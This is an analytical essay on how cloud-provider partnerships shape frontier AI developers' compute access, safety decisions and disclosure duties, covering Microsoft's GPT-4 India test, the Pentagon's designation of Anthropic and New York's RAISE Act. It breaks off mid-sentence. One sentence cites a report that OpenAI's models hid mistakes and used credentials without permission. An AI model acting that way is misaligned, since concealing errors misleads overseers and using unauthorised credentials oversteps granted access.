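Developers treat compute as essential. Anthropic warned that without enough compute, it might be unable to train competitive models or serve its customers properly. But staying close to the frontier takes less compute than leading it. Openly downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, which cites Epoch AI. In August 2026, open models processed more than half of the text traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there, so customers do pay for the lead that extra compute helps to create.

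Compute suppliers have power at the moment because capacity is scarce. The ownership figures are weaker evidence that few companies supply compute than they look, because a quarter of the market is not a monopoly. Anthropic normally books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. When demand exceeded its supply in the third quarter of 2026, it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. By May, hourly GPU rental prices had risen by about 30% in the year. With every data centre full, even a provider with 5% of the market can charge a lot, and a developer that loses one supplier may not find another in time.

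Suppliers differ greatly in how much they compete with their customers. Anthropic names Google and OpenAI as its main competitors among frontier developers, so Google is the clearest example of a supplier that competes with its customer. Amazon and Microsoft also train models, but their labs appear to be less advanced. Oracle and CoreWeave mostly rent out chips and have no leading model to protect.

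In the confidential draft quoted by Reuters, Anthropic warned investors that its reliance on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and "adversely affect our access to compute". Cloud providers that resell Claude learn about Anthropic's prices and terms, and this might influence how they allocate compute and how hard they try to sell Claude. At the end of 2025, Amazon and Google were responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic. Anthropic added in the public filing that providers might favour their own models in pricing, placement, integration or access to capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

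Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a listed risk is not evidence that Amazon or Google has mistreated Anthropic. The best public evidence of a supplier using its power over an AI developer is still a British regulator's finding that Microsoft's position in compute let it put significant pressure on OpenAI, but the regulator withheld the details.

### What a shareholding does to the incentive

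A company that can foreclose a competitor may not gain by doing so. Robert Bork and other University of Chicago economists and lawyers argued that a monopoly supplier can already take its full profit through its price and has little to gain from destroying a good customer. Janusz Ordover, Garth Saloner and Steven Salop answered in *Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure* (1990) with a model of two suppliers. If one merges with a customer and stops selling to that customer's competitor, the other supplier faces less competition and can raise its price. The competitor then has higher costs, and the merged company gains. David Reiffen (1992) objected that the merged company would be tempted to start selling again as soon as the price went up.

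The cloud providers have bought minority stakes in AI developers instead of merging with them, which changes their incentive to refuse service to developers. Suppose Northcloud trains its own models, owns 15% of Larch, and rents servers to both Larch and its competitor Birch. Refusing to supply Larch would reduce Larch's profit by $10 million, while refusing to supply Birch would raise Larch's profit by $10 million because Larch would pick up Birch's customers.

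| Effect on Northcloud's profit | Refuses Larch | Refuses Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Lost server business | −$4 million | −$4 million |
| Extra sales of its own models | +$5 million | +$3 million |
| Total without shares in Larch | +$1 million | −$1 million |
| 15% of the change in Larch's profit | −$1.5 million | +$1.5 million |
| Total with shares in Larch | −$0.5 million | +$0.5 million |

Without its shares in Larch, Northcloud would gain by cutting off Larch and lose by cutting off Birch. Owning the shares reverses both results, which protects Larch and puts its competitors at risk.

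In *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (2000), Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop distinguish financial interest from control. An investor with a purely financial stake in a competitor has less reason to compete hard, because it shares in the competitor's profits. An investor with control can also change what the competitor does. Nadav Levy, Yossi Spiegel and David Gilo (2018) studied investors that buy part of a supplier or customer to shut out rivals. A controlling shareholder with a small stake can be especially dangerous, because the other shareholders bear most of the cost of turning business away.

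Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that "strategic business partners" hold most of its non-voting shares, while a special share gives its co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Partners such as Amazon and Google therefore can't vote to make Anthropic compete less. They can still choose whom to supply, but each would lose money on its Anthropic shares if it withheld compute from the company. A small developer with no cloud provider among its shareholders is more exposed to losing its supply, and would be much less likely to have a public prospectus that discloses the risk.

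### More suppliers and lower costs

Developers have more choice than they did when Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider. OpenAI added Google and Amazon in 2025. Anthropic uses Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceXAI and CoreWeave, and expects to spend more than $20 billion with AMD. These deals make it harder for one supplier to dictate terms, and the largest developers are now such important customers that suppliers worry about losing them.

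SpaceXAI does not fit the foreclosure argument well. It trains its own models and had less compute than any of the other four developers at the end of 2025, yet it rented an entire data centre to a direct competitor for up to $15 billion a year. This seems consistent with Reiffen's objection that selling is more profitable than refusing if the price is high enough. However, SpaceXAI can cancel the agreements, so it could still refuse to supply the competitor later.

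New suppliers have also entered the market, though some needed help from established ones. Five companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for Anthropic's use. According to Epoch AI, Google has promised conditional support if Fluidstack, the cloud company renting the buildings, stops paying. Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth, at least while established suppliers accept part of the risk. An entrant that can borrow only with Google's backing adds capacity but does little to reduce dependence on Google.

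Size also has advantages. A big cloud provider can spread the cost of designing a chip over millions of units, negotiate better prices for electricity and equipment, and rent out idle capacity. Anthropic told investors that selling through the three largest clouds gave it a reach that no single company could easily copy. Splitting that capacity among many small providers might make compute more expensive for everyone, including the small developers that the foreclosure argument is meant to protect.

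A list of suppliers can still make a developer's access to computing power look more secure than it is, because most of the suppliers' chips come from TSMC and contracted capacity can arrive late. In an interview with Morningstar, the analyst Rolfes wanted to know how much of Anthropic's capacity for 2027 and 2028 was under contract, how much was under construction, and what the financial consequences would be if it arrived late.

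### What Ferguson and Holyoak accepted

In the final section of their 2025 study, FTC staff suggested that the partnerships might limit other companies' access to compute and engineers, make it harder for developers to switch providers, and give cloud providers sensitive information that nobody else had. Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted to publish the study but dissented from this section, and each joined the other's statement.

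Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, wrote that Congress, state officials and the public "deserve to understand how these partnerships work". He valued what FTC staff had learned from company documents, and he wanted the agency to keep large technology companies from controlling AI developers to weaken competition. But he thought the staff's study was too quick and too narrow to support broad conclusions. He considered its section on effects speculative and told readers to skip it or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". He also warned that hasty regulation could stifle the technology or drive it abroad.

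Holyoak (2025) said in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* that the study left "no doubt" that Google, Amazon and Microsoft played significant roles in shaping AI products and markets. She suggested that future research look at whether contracts between cloud providers and developers restricted free speech in consumer products.

The two commissioners' objection is fair. A contract can show that a cloud provider has a right, but showing that the right harmed competition takes evidence about prices, refusals and lost customers. The objection is also narrow, because neither commissioner thought that the public had learned too much about the partnerships. Ferguson became the FTC's chairman three days after objecting.

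### Cloud inquiries since the study

The FTC has concentrated on Microsoft. Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that the agency had opened a broad investigation into Microsoft's cloud services, software licences and AI. In March 2025, it reported that the investigation was continuing under Ferguson.

The CMA finished a two-year investigation of the UK cloud market in July 2025. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of customers' spending, and fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year. The investigation's panel attributed the low switching rate partly to technical obstacles and charges for moving data out. It also found that Microsoft's licensing terms disadvantaged Amazon and Google by making Microsoft software more expensive to run on competing clouds. It recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft *strategic market status*, which would let the regulator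 set rules of conduct for each company.

In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should count as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, even though they did not meet the usual size thresholds. It aimed to finish them within about a year. A separate investigation concerned whether the Act's rules suited cloud services. Another EU law, the Data Act, bans charges for switching cloud provider from January 12, 2027.

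These inquiries support the claim that leaving a cloud provider is hard, but they mostly concern ordinary business customers that store data and run software. A frontier developer negotiates its own contract, often with several providers bidding, and worries more about getting enough chips than about fees for moving data. Cheaper switching would help it only if another provider had spare chips.

### Who gets to build advanced AI

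Some critics are more concerned about power than prices. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it began the partnership study, warned in the New York Times in May 2023 that a handful of companies controlled the cloud services and computing power that start-ups needed to develop AI. In December 2023, Amba Kak, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in MIT Technology Review that almost every AI start-up and research lab depended on the large technology companies. In April 2025, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden questioned Google and Microsoft about their partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI. Holyoak's concern about speech comes from the other side of American politics, but it reflects a similar fear that a few private contracts could decide matters that affect everyone.

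A cloud provider could charge every customer a fair rate and still decide which developers get computing power. For now, providers would have to act together to keep a well-funded developer out, and their competition for OpenAI's and Anthropic's business suggests that they are not doing so. A developer that needs a gigawatt of computing capacity but has no well-known backers is in a weaker position, because suppliers can sell the same chips to customers they already know.

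In the clearest case of exclusion so far, the United States tightened its export controls, after which Nvidia paused official sales of its H20 chip to China and Huawei overtook it as the main source of new AI computing power there. Restricting one dominant designer was much easier than restricting hundreds would have been. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that this concentration makes compute a practical way for governments to oversee AI. They also warned that such oversight could centralise power, because a government that can deny chips to a dangerous project can deny them to other projects too.

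## How partners can affect safety decisions

A partner that supplies a developer's chips, sells its models or pays some of its costs may affect how long the developer tests a model, when the model is released and what customers are allowed to do with it. Developers make most of these decisions in private, so outsiders usually see only the result.

A partner that could influence a safety decision may not have done so. Suppose Northcloud, the invented cloud provider, could cut off Larch's servers, and Larch releases a model after two weeks of testing instead of the planned four. Larch might just have been trying to release before its competitor Birch. To blame Northcloud, an outsider would need evidence that Northcloud wanted the earlier date, that Larch knew this, and that Larch would otherwise have kept testing.

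### A partner that releases the model itself

A licence can give a partner a copy of a model and the right to build products with it. The partner can then give users access to the model before the developer has finished checking it.

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review models before release. Microsoft described it to the British government before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review, either before a model's first release or before its later use in a product. Their teams then documented for the board how they had identified, measured and reduced risks. Microsoft also did its own second review, of the finished product. Microsoft doesn't explain in this part of its account what would happen if the two companies disagreed.

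In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without waiting for the board. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, testified about the test at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. The court dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but those claims did not depend on the India test. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that Microsoft denied the story when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, raised it publicly. Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 in India.

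The details are less certain and come from an investigation that Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in The New Yorker in April 2026, based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Farrow and Marantz reported that OpenAI had advised against the test, but that nobody had told OpenAI's leaders about it at the time. Both could be true if more junior staff gave the advice. Tasha McCauley, one of OpenAI's directors, reportedly heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it.

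This is good evidence that a partner bypassed a safety process, but not that anyone was harmed. Campbell said the model posed no huge risk, but she objected because OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

Microsoft made three statements that may all be accurate, but someone who read them together still wouldn't have known that people in India had used GPT-4 before the joint board reviewed it. In February 2023 Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". In a document about Bing that April, Microsoft (2023) wrote that it had worked with GPT-4 for months before the model's public release. Later that year it told the British government that the joint board had reviewed GPT-4.

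Developers can also skip a review without a partner's involvement. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had said a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need to go to the board, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. A missed review alone therefore does not show that a partner was responsible.

### A partner that holds the weights

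A developer that rents servers keeps its models' weights in someone else's data centre. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. The developer can limit which of its own staff can access the weights, but the cloud provider secures the building, the hardware and its own administrators' accounts.

A licence can give even more people access. According to Lokmat Times, The Wall Street Journal reported that only a few teams inside Microsoft could access the weights and code of OpenAI's models. The report relies on unnamed sources and is not evidence of a leak, but a thief could bribe or trick anyone with access. If 40 people at Larch can copy a model and Northcloud gives 60 of its own engineers the same access, a thief has 100 possible targets instead of 40.

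OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the "storage" of its most advanced models, along with their development, use and deployment, as a possible source of severe harm. A large cloud provider may be better than a young company at preventing such harm. Microsoft has long hired people to attack its own systems and has had a team doing this for AI since 2018. A developer with weak security could make its model weights safer by moving them to a partner's servers, even though more people could then access them.

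### A supplier that takes back capacity

Losing servers can affect safety even if the supplier has no opinion about safety. Suppose Larch rents 1,000 servers from Northcloud and uses 900 to serve customers and 100 to test new models. Northcloud then takes back 100. If Larch keeps serving everyone, it has no servers left for testing. If it keeps all 100 test servers, it has to turn away a ninth of its customers.

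The evidence that partners influence safety decisions through this kind of pressure is weak. SpaceXAI could put pressure on Anthropic by cancelling their agreements, but having that right doesn't show that SpaceXAI has used it to change a decision at Anthropic. The closest thing to a documented case is the British regulator's finding about Microsoft and OpenAI, and the published part of that decision concerns OpenAI's sales and its work with other clouds.

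A supplier could use the same power to make a developer more careful. For example, Northcloud might worry about its own reputation and refuse to host a model until Larch finished testing it.

### An investor that pays when sales grow

Revenue targets, like those attached to part of Google's funding for Anthropic, can make a delay more expensive. Suppose Larch earns $9 million a month and expects a new model to raise that to $12 million. Northcloud will make its next investment only if Larch earns $120 million in a year. If Larch releases the model with five months of the year left, it will earn:

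(7 × $9 million) + (5 × $12 million) = $123 million

If it spends two more months on testing, it will earn:

(9 × $9 million) + (3 × $12 million) = $117 million

The extra testing costs Larch $6 million in sales and all of Northcloud's investment. Larch's managers would feel this pressure even if nobody at Northcloud knew about the safety test.

Public evidence shows that Anthropic has this incentive, but not that it has affected a safety decision. The company says it has exceeded Google's targets, so they may never have affected a release. It also has other reasons to hurry. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its own research. He also concludes that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but would slow down only if the rest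 of the industry did too. A developer with no investors among its suppliers would face the same competition.

### A government that presses through partners

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27 the government told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a "supply-chain risk", a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries. Military contractors, suppliers and partners had to end their commercial ties with Anthropic, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

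Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, but the threat to its partnerships was much larger. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the US military. Taken literally, the order would have made them choose between that business and Anthropic, which depended on them for much of its compute and almost half its sales.

Hegseth made the formal decision on March 3 under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation provisionally on March 26 and permanently on August 27. She found that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Lin thought the proposal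 was inconsistent with a real fear that the company would sabotage its own product. She added that the Pentagon could choose another AI supplier.

On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The court accepted that Anthropic had no bad motive but held that the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, did not require one, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

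The DC Circuit majority reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its contractual restrictions "through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. By this reasoning, the government could treat a safeguard trained into the model as a reason to exclude it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed, arguing that Congress wrote the law to deal with threats such as foreign sabotage, not a US company that openly built restrictions into its products.

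The ruling exposes contractors that use Claude in government work to legal risk and disruption, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). The Pentagon had already told some of them to remove Anthropic's products from certain systems. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

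The evidence of pressure is stronger here than in any of the commercial cases, because officials applied it openly and two courts examined the record. But Anthropic kept its restrictions, and its largest partners stayed. Amazon and Google both expanded their deals in April. Lin had already blocked the broader designation, so these deals don't show what either company would have done if the designation had stayed in force.

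Other developers may react differently. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that its ruling could discourage companies from adopting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. This prediction is plausible, especially for a developer with less money and fewer suppliers than Anthropic.

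### Who is responsible when a cloud provider sells the model

In September 2026 Microsoft began selling OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through Foundry, its cloud service for AI models (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books*). A company that buys the model there is Microsoft's customer, but OpenAI trained it, so if something goes wrong, Microsoft and OpenAI may each have only part of the information.

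OpenAI and Microsoft have separate safety frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published its governance framework in May to explain how it meets Californian and European requirements, but it still bases its main decisions on an older document, the Preparedness Framework. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets thresholds for risks that include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. If only Microsoft considered a model too dangerous, it could refuse to sell it, but OpenAI could still sell it elsewhere. If only OpenAI considered the model too dangerous, it would need a right to stop Microsoft from using the copy it already had.

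Microsoft and OpenAI have acknowledged this overlap for years. In 2023, Microsoft told the British government that anyone who wanted a full account of how it deployed OpenAI's models should read both companies' submissions together. *Microsoft tightens AI governance as agentic risks rise* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Microsoft has since reorganised its internal rules to deal separately with models, the platforms that offer them and the applications that people use. This helps Microsoft's staff know which rules apply to their work, but outsiders still need to know where Microsoft's duties end and OpenAI's begin.

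Misuse can be hard to detect when a developer and its cloud partner each see only part of it. Microsoft said in 2023 that its cloud checked customers' requests to OpenAI's models, and the models' answers, for harmful content. Suppose a criminal asks Larch's own chatbot to find a weakness in a bank's software, then uses the same model through Northcloud to write the attack. Larch sees what looks like a security check, and Northcloud sees an ordinary programming task. They could recognise the attack only by sharing information, which might also expose the private data of honest customers.

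A cloud provider can also add protection that the developer can't. Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download, so it couldn't monitor every copy, but Microsoft turned on its own safety filters by default for the copies it hosted.

Incident reporting raises a similar problem, because customers may report incidents to the partner instead of the developer. OpenAI has a response plan under which automated monitoring, employees or users can flag an incident, according to BlockPort's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. One OpenAI company is responsible for its duties in the EU and another for those in California. In September 2026 OpenAI also introduced a formal process for investigating and publishing cases of worrying behaviour by its models, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (2026).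 But a hospital that bought the model from Microsoft would probably complain to Microsoft. OpenAI can investigate only the incidents it hears about, so its contract with Microsoft needs to say who must report incidents to whom, and how quickly, whatever the law requires of each company.

### Developers' own safeguards

Anthropic's partners can't outvote its founders, who hold a special share. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and Axios notes that it must balance its shareholders' interests with developing AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This gives its directors a legal reason to accept a delay that costs investors money.

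The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, elects most of Anthropic's directors. It has five members with no financial interest in the company, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. But Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thinks it looks more like a good governance body than a safety body. The founders' share therefore protects Anthropic's safety decisions from its investors but also makes those decisions depend more on the founders.

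OpenAI relies on its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, to protect its safety decisions. Before OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. The foundation appoints the company's directors, who must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide on safety and security. The foundation's safety committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. The India test suggests this protection may have a gap, because an order to OpenAI does not automatically bind a partner that has its own copy of the model.

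Legal powers can also be hard to use, as Altman's brief dismissal in 2023 showed. Helen Toner, who lost her OpenAI board seat as a result, later wrote with McCauley that "self-governance mechanisms like those employed by OpenAI will not suffice", according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*. They had lost the dispute, but had seen firsthand how much pressure a partner and employees could put on a board.

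Partners have also strengthened safety. Microsoft and OpenAI created their joint board before any law required one, although Microsoft later bypassed it in India. Testers from both companies tried to break GPT-4 before it went into Bing's chatbot, and Microsoft then limited the length of conversations because the chatbot tended to drift in long ones. Judging a partner's effect on safety therefore requires looking at particular decisions as well as how much power the partner has.

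### Facts that would reveal influence

Some of the most useful facts are already in contracts or company records:

| Fact | Suggests that the partner has influence | Suggests that the developer is independent |
|---|---|---|
| When a model passed its safety review and when the partner's customers first used it | Customers used it first | The review came first |
| Who can stop the partner from releasing the model | Only the partner | The developer can, at any time |
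| What the partner asked for on tests, release dates or restrictions | The developer changed its plans and had no other reason to | The developer refused and lost nothing |
| What happens to funding targets during a safety delay | The deadline stays the same | The deadline moves |
| How much notice a supplier must give before it takes back servers | Less time than the developer needs to replace them | Enough time to find others |

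None of these facts is conclusive alone. A developer may agree to a partner's request because it is a good idea, and a contract that lets the developer stop a release is of little use if nobody tells the developer about the release. Records of partners' requests and developers' answers would be the best evidence, but they are also the most likely to contain trade secrets.

Ownership and voting rights are easier to publish. Before Anthropic filed its prospectus, PitchBook (2026) could not tell investors whether the founders would have voting control or whether the trust would keep its role. The filing disclosed both. For the India test, outsiders would have needed only the dates on which GPT-4 first answered a Bing user and the joint board approved it.

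## What must be disclosed today

No law in the United States or the EU requires a frontier developer to publish a full account of its partnerships. Outsiders learn parts of the story through laws with other purposes, such as protecting investors, reviewing mergers and keeping advanced chips out of China. The main duties as of December 2026 are:

| Law | Who reports | To whom | When | Main penalty |
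|---|---|---|---|---|
| US securities law | Companies that sell shares to the public | The SEC, which publishes the filings | Before the sale, then every quarter and after major events | Fines and investors' lawsuits |
| US rules on large shareholders | Owners of more than 5% of a class of voting shares | The SEC, which publishes the reports | Within five business days, or later for some passive investors | Fines |
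| RAISE Act, section 1428 (New York) | Large frontier developers | The state's financial regulator | From January 1, 2027, then every two years or after a material change | $1,000 a day |
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers | The public and the state's emergency office | When they release a model, and within 15 days of a serious incident | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market | The European Commission, often only on request | Documents must be ready when the model goes on sale | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
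| US premerger rules | Buyer and target | The FTC and the Justice Department | Before the deal closes | More than $50,000 a day |
| US export rule on remote use of chips | Chip suppliers and data-centre operators | The Commerce Department | Before a shipment or a change of use, with some monthly reports | Fines and prison |

### Contracts, customers and commitments

Securities law makes more contract terms public than the other disclosure rules do, but it generally applies only to companies that sell shares to the public. These companies can first submit a draft confidentially, as Anthropic (2026) did on June 1, but must publish it at least 15 days before presenting the offering to investors. Anthropic set a price range 15 days after publishing its prospectus, and investors had about three weeks in all to study commitments that run for up to two decades.

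After listing, a company publishes quarterly and annual reports. It must also announce an important new contract outside its ordinary business within four business days, which is why AMD's warrant for OpenAI became public quickly.

A company has to attach its material contracts to its filings. Contracts signed in the ordinary course of business are exempt, unless the company's business depends substantially on them or another exception applies. It can be unclear whether a cloud contract is exempt, because buying compute is routine for an AI developer, but losing its only supplier could shut it down. Anthropic has three large cloud providers, so it can argue that it does not depend substantially on any one of them. That may be why it attached none of their contracts to its October filing. Since 2019 companies have been able to black out details in attached contracts without the SEC's prior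 permission, although SEC staff can ask for the full text afterwards.

The related-party rule has a much lower threshold. A company must disclose dealings worth more than $120,000 with its directors, senior executives, their close relatives, and anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of its voting shares. Anthropic would have to disclose a $130,000 consulting contract with a director, but the rule does not cover Amazon's contract for at least $110 billion, because Amazon has no votes. Anthropic's narrow definition of a major shareholder, which kept Amazon and Google out of parts of its October prospectus, therefore matches the federal one. Accounting rules are somewhat broader, because they also treat a company as a related party if it can influence another so strongly that the other might not fully pursue its own interests. Applying that test requires deciding how much influence a supplier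 has.

Accounting rules also require a company to publish how much revenue it gets from any customer that provides at least 10% of its annual total, though not the customer's name. OpenAI's payments came to almost 11% of Microsoft's revenue in one quarter of 2026, so OpenAI would meet the threshold if that share held for a year. A customer can spend more at a larger supplier without triggering the rule. Amazon's revenue in 2024 was $638 billion, so a customer would have had to pay it almost $64 billion that year to reach 10%. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average $11 billion a year.

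A listed company must also explain its material cash needs, including payments it has promised under contracts. Because of this duty, investors could read about Anthropic's minimum commitments without seeing the contracts. Suppliers must likewise report revenue they have contracted but not yet earned, but they can give one total for all customers. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Google's deal to supply Anthropic appeared in Google's filings only as part of its total cloud backlog, and Amazon's filings referred to an "amended commercial arrangement". SpaceX's prospectus, by contrast, gave the monthly price of its smaller deal with Anthropic, the end date of May 2029 and the right to cancel. Suppliers' accounts may therefore give less detail about larger deals than about smaller ones.

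Investors can sue a company, its directors and its banks if a prospectus contains a materially false statement or leaves out a material fact that it needed to include. A private developer that sells no shares to the public faces none of these reporting duties, even if its contracts are just as large.

### Shareholders without votes

Two federal rules require the disclosure of large shareholders, and both cover only voting shares. The first requires a company to list everyone it knows to own more than 5% of any class of its voting securities, according to the wording reproduced in LegalFix's *Security ownership of certain beneficial owners and management*. The second requires anyone who acquires more than 5% of a "voting class" to file a Schedule 13D or 13G, according to the SEC's guide to *Schedules 13D and 13G*. The fuller report, 13D, is due within five business days, according to Global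 Relay's *SEC Beneficial Ownership Rule*.

Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so neither rule covers them. Neither rule would apply even to an investor that owned half of a listed AI developer through non-voting shares.

Rights to obtain votes later are treated more strictly. Under the SEC's definition of a beneficial owner, reproduced by GPO (2010), the US government's publisher, a person already counts as owning a share if they have the right to acquire it within 60 days. The current text in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, adds those future shares to the total when it calculates that person's percentage. Suppose Larch has 85 voting shares, and Northcloud owns 15 non-voting shares that it can swap for voting ones whenever it likes:

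15 ÷ (85 + 15) = 15%

Northcloud would have to report a 15% stake, but if its shares gained votes only when it sold them to someone else, its reportable stake would be zero.

Anthropic chose the second arrangement. Its non-voting Class N shares convert to voting Class A shares only when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). Amazon apparently can't vote these shares itself, though it can sell them to a buyer who could. This protects Anthropic's independence and keeps Amazon outside the reporting rules.

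Anthropic published Amazon's and Google's percentages anyway. A prospectus must include any further material facts that investors need to avoid being misled, and this general duty may have required Anthropic to publish them. A separate rule covers arrangements that could later change who controls a company. SEC staff have advised companies to consider whether events such as a borrower's insolvency make a change of control foreseeable. Notes that convert into non-voting shares would seldom fall under this rule.

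Before the listing, Amazon reported $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on Anthropic for the first quarter of 2026 but did not disclose what percentage it owned, as Fortune (2026) noted in June. Analysts had to estimate the stake from those gains and put it in the mid-to-high teens of percent.

Smaller investors can remain unnamed even after a company goes public. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic's prospectus does not individually name investors that own less than 5% and are not selling shares in the offering. GIC, a fund owned by the government of Singapore, is below that level, though it had reportedly invested more than $4.5 billion in Anthropic. Its investment is known from the press and company announcements.

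Congress created a federal register of private companies' beneficial owners, the people who really own or control them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all US companies from it. Holland & Knight's *New York LLC Transparency Act* (2026) explains that New York's register relies on the federal definitions and so now covers only limited liability companies formed abroad. Neither the public nor the authorities can find out from either register who owns OpenAI.

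### New York's section 1428

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, comes closer to a partnership disclosure rule because part of it deals with developers' owners. Under the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), a *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

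Under section 1428, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statute, New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires the statement to contain:

- every name under which the developer does business
- the addresses of its headquarters and New York offices
- three contacts for government questions
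- its large owners

If the developer or its ultimate parent is private, the developer must list everyone who beneficially owns an interest of 5% or more, or did so in the previous five years. If either is publicly traded, the developer must list only those with 50% or more.

The section does not mention compute contracts, loans, revenue shares or board seats. A partnership alone does not require a cloud provider to file. Companies that only host or license other people's models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Google has to file because it trains frontier models itself, but its statement would not need to cover its dealings with Anthropic.

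A partner's revenue counts toward the revenue test if the partner is an *affiliate*, meaning a person or company that controls the developer, is under its control, or has the same controlling owner. Suppose Larch trains a frontier model and earns $100 million a year, while Northcloud earns $50 billion. If Northcloud controls Larch, their combined revenue makes Larch a large frontier developer, and it has to file. If Northcloud has only 15% of the shares, no votes and a contract to supply all of Larch's servers, it probably doesn't control Larch, so Larch can leave out Northcloud's revenue and has nothing to file. The law doesn't define "control", so it's unclear how the test applies to cases between these two.

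A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the system. The department has opened a registration portal and told large developers to register by January 1, according to a November guide in the National Law Review (2026). Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the reported information changes materially.

The office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day that it fails to file or to correct false information. A year's delay would cost $365,000, which Anthropic earned roughly every three minutes in the third quarter of 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the state's attorney general can also seek $1 million for a missing statement, or $3 million for repeat violations. The National Law Review guide treats the two sets of penalties as separate. The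 Paypers (2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that don't register.

### Anthropic and OpenAI under the New York rule

The statute doesn't say whether an "interest" means a share of a company's value or of its votes. For Anthropic, the two readings give completely different lists of holders. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and roughly 14% of its shares but have no votes. Financial Express reports that a company called Founder LLC owns the co-founders' special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes. That share has no financial value.

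Suppose that Anthropic had the same owners but had stayed private:

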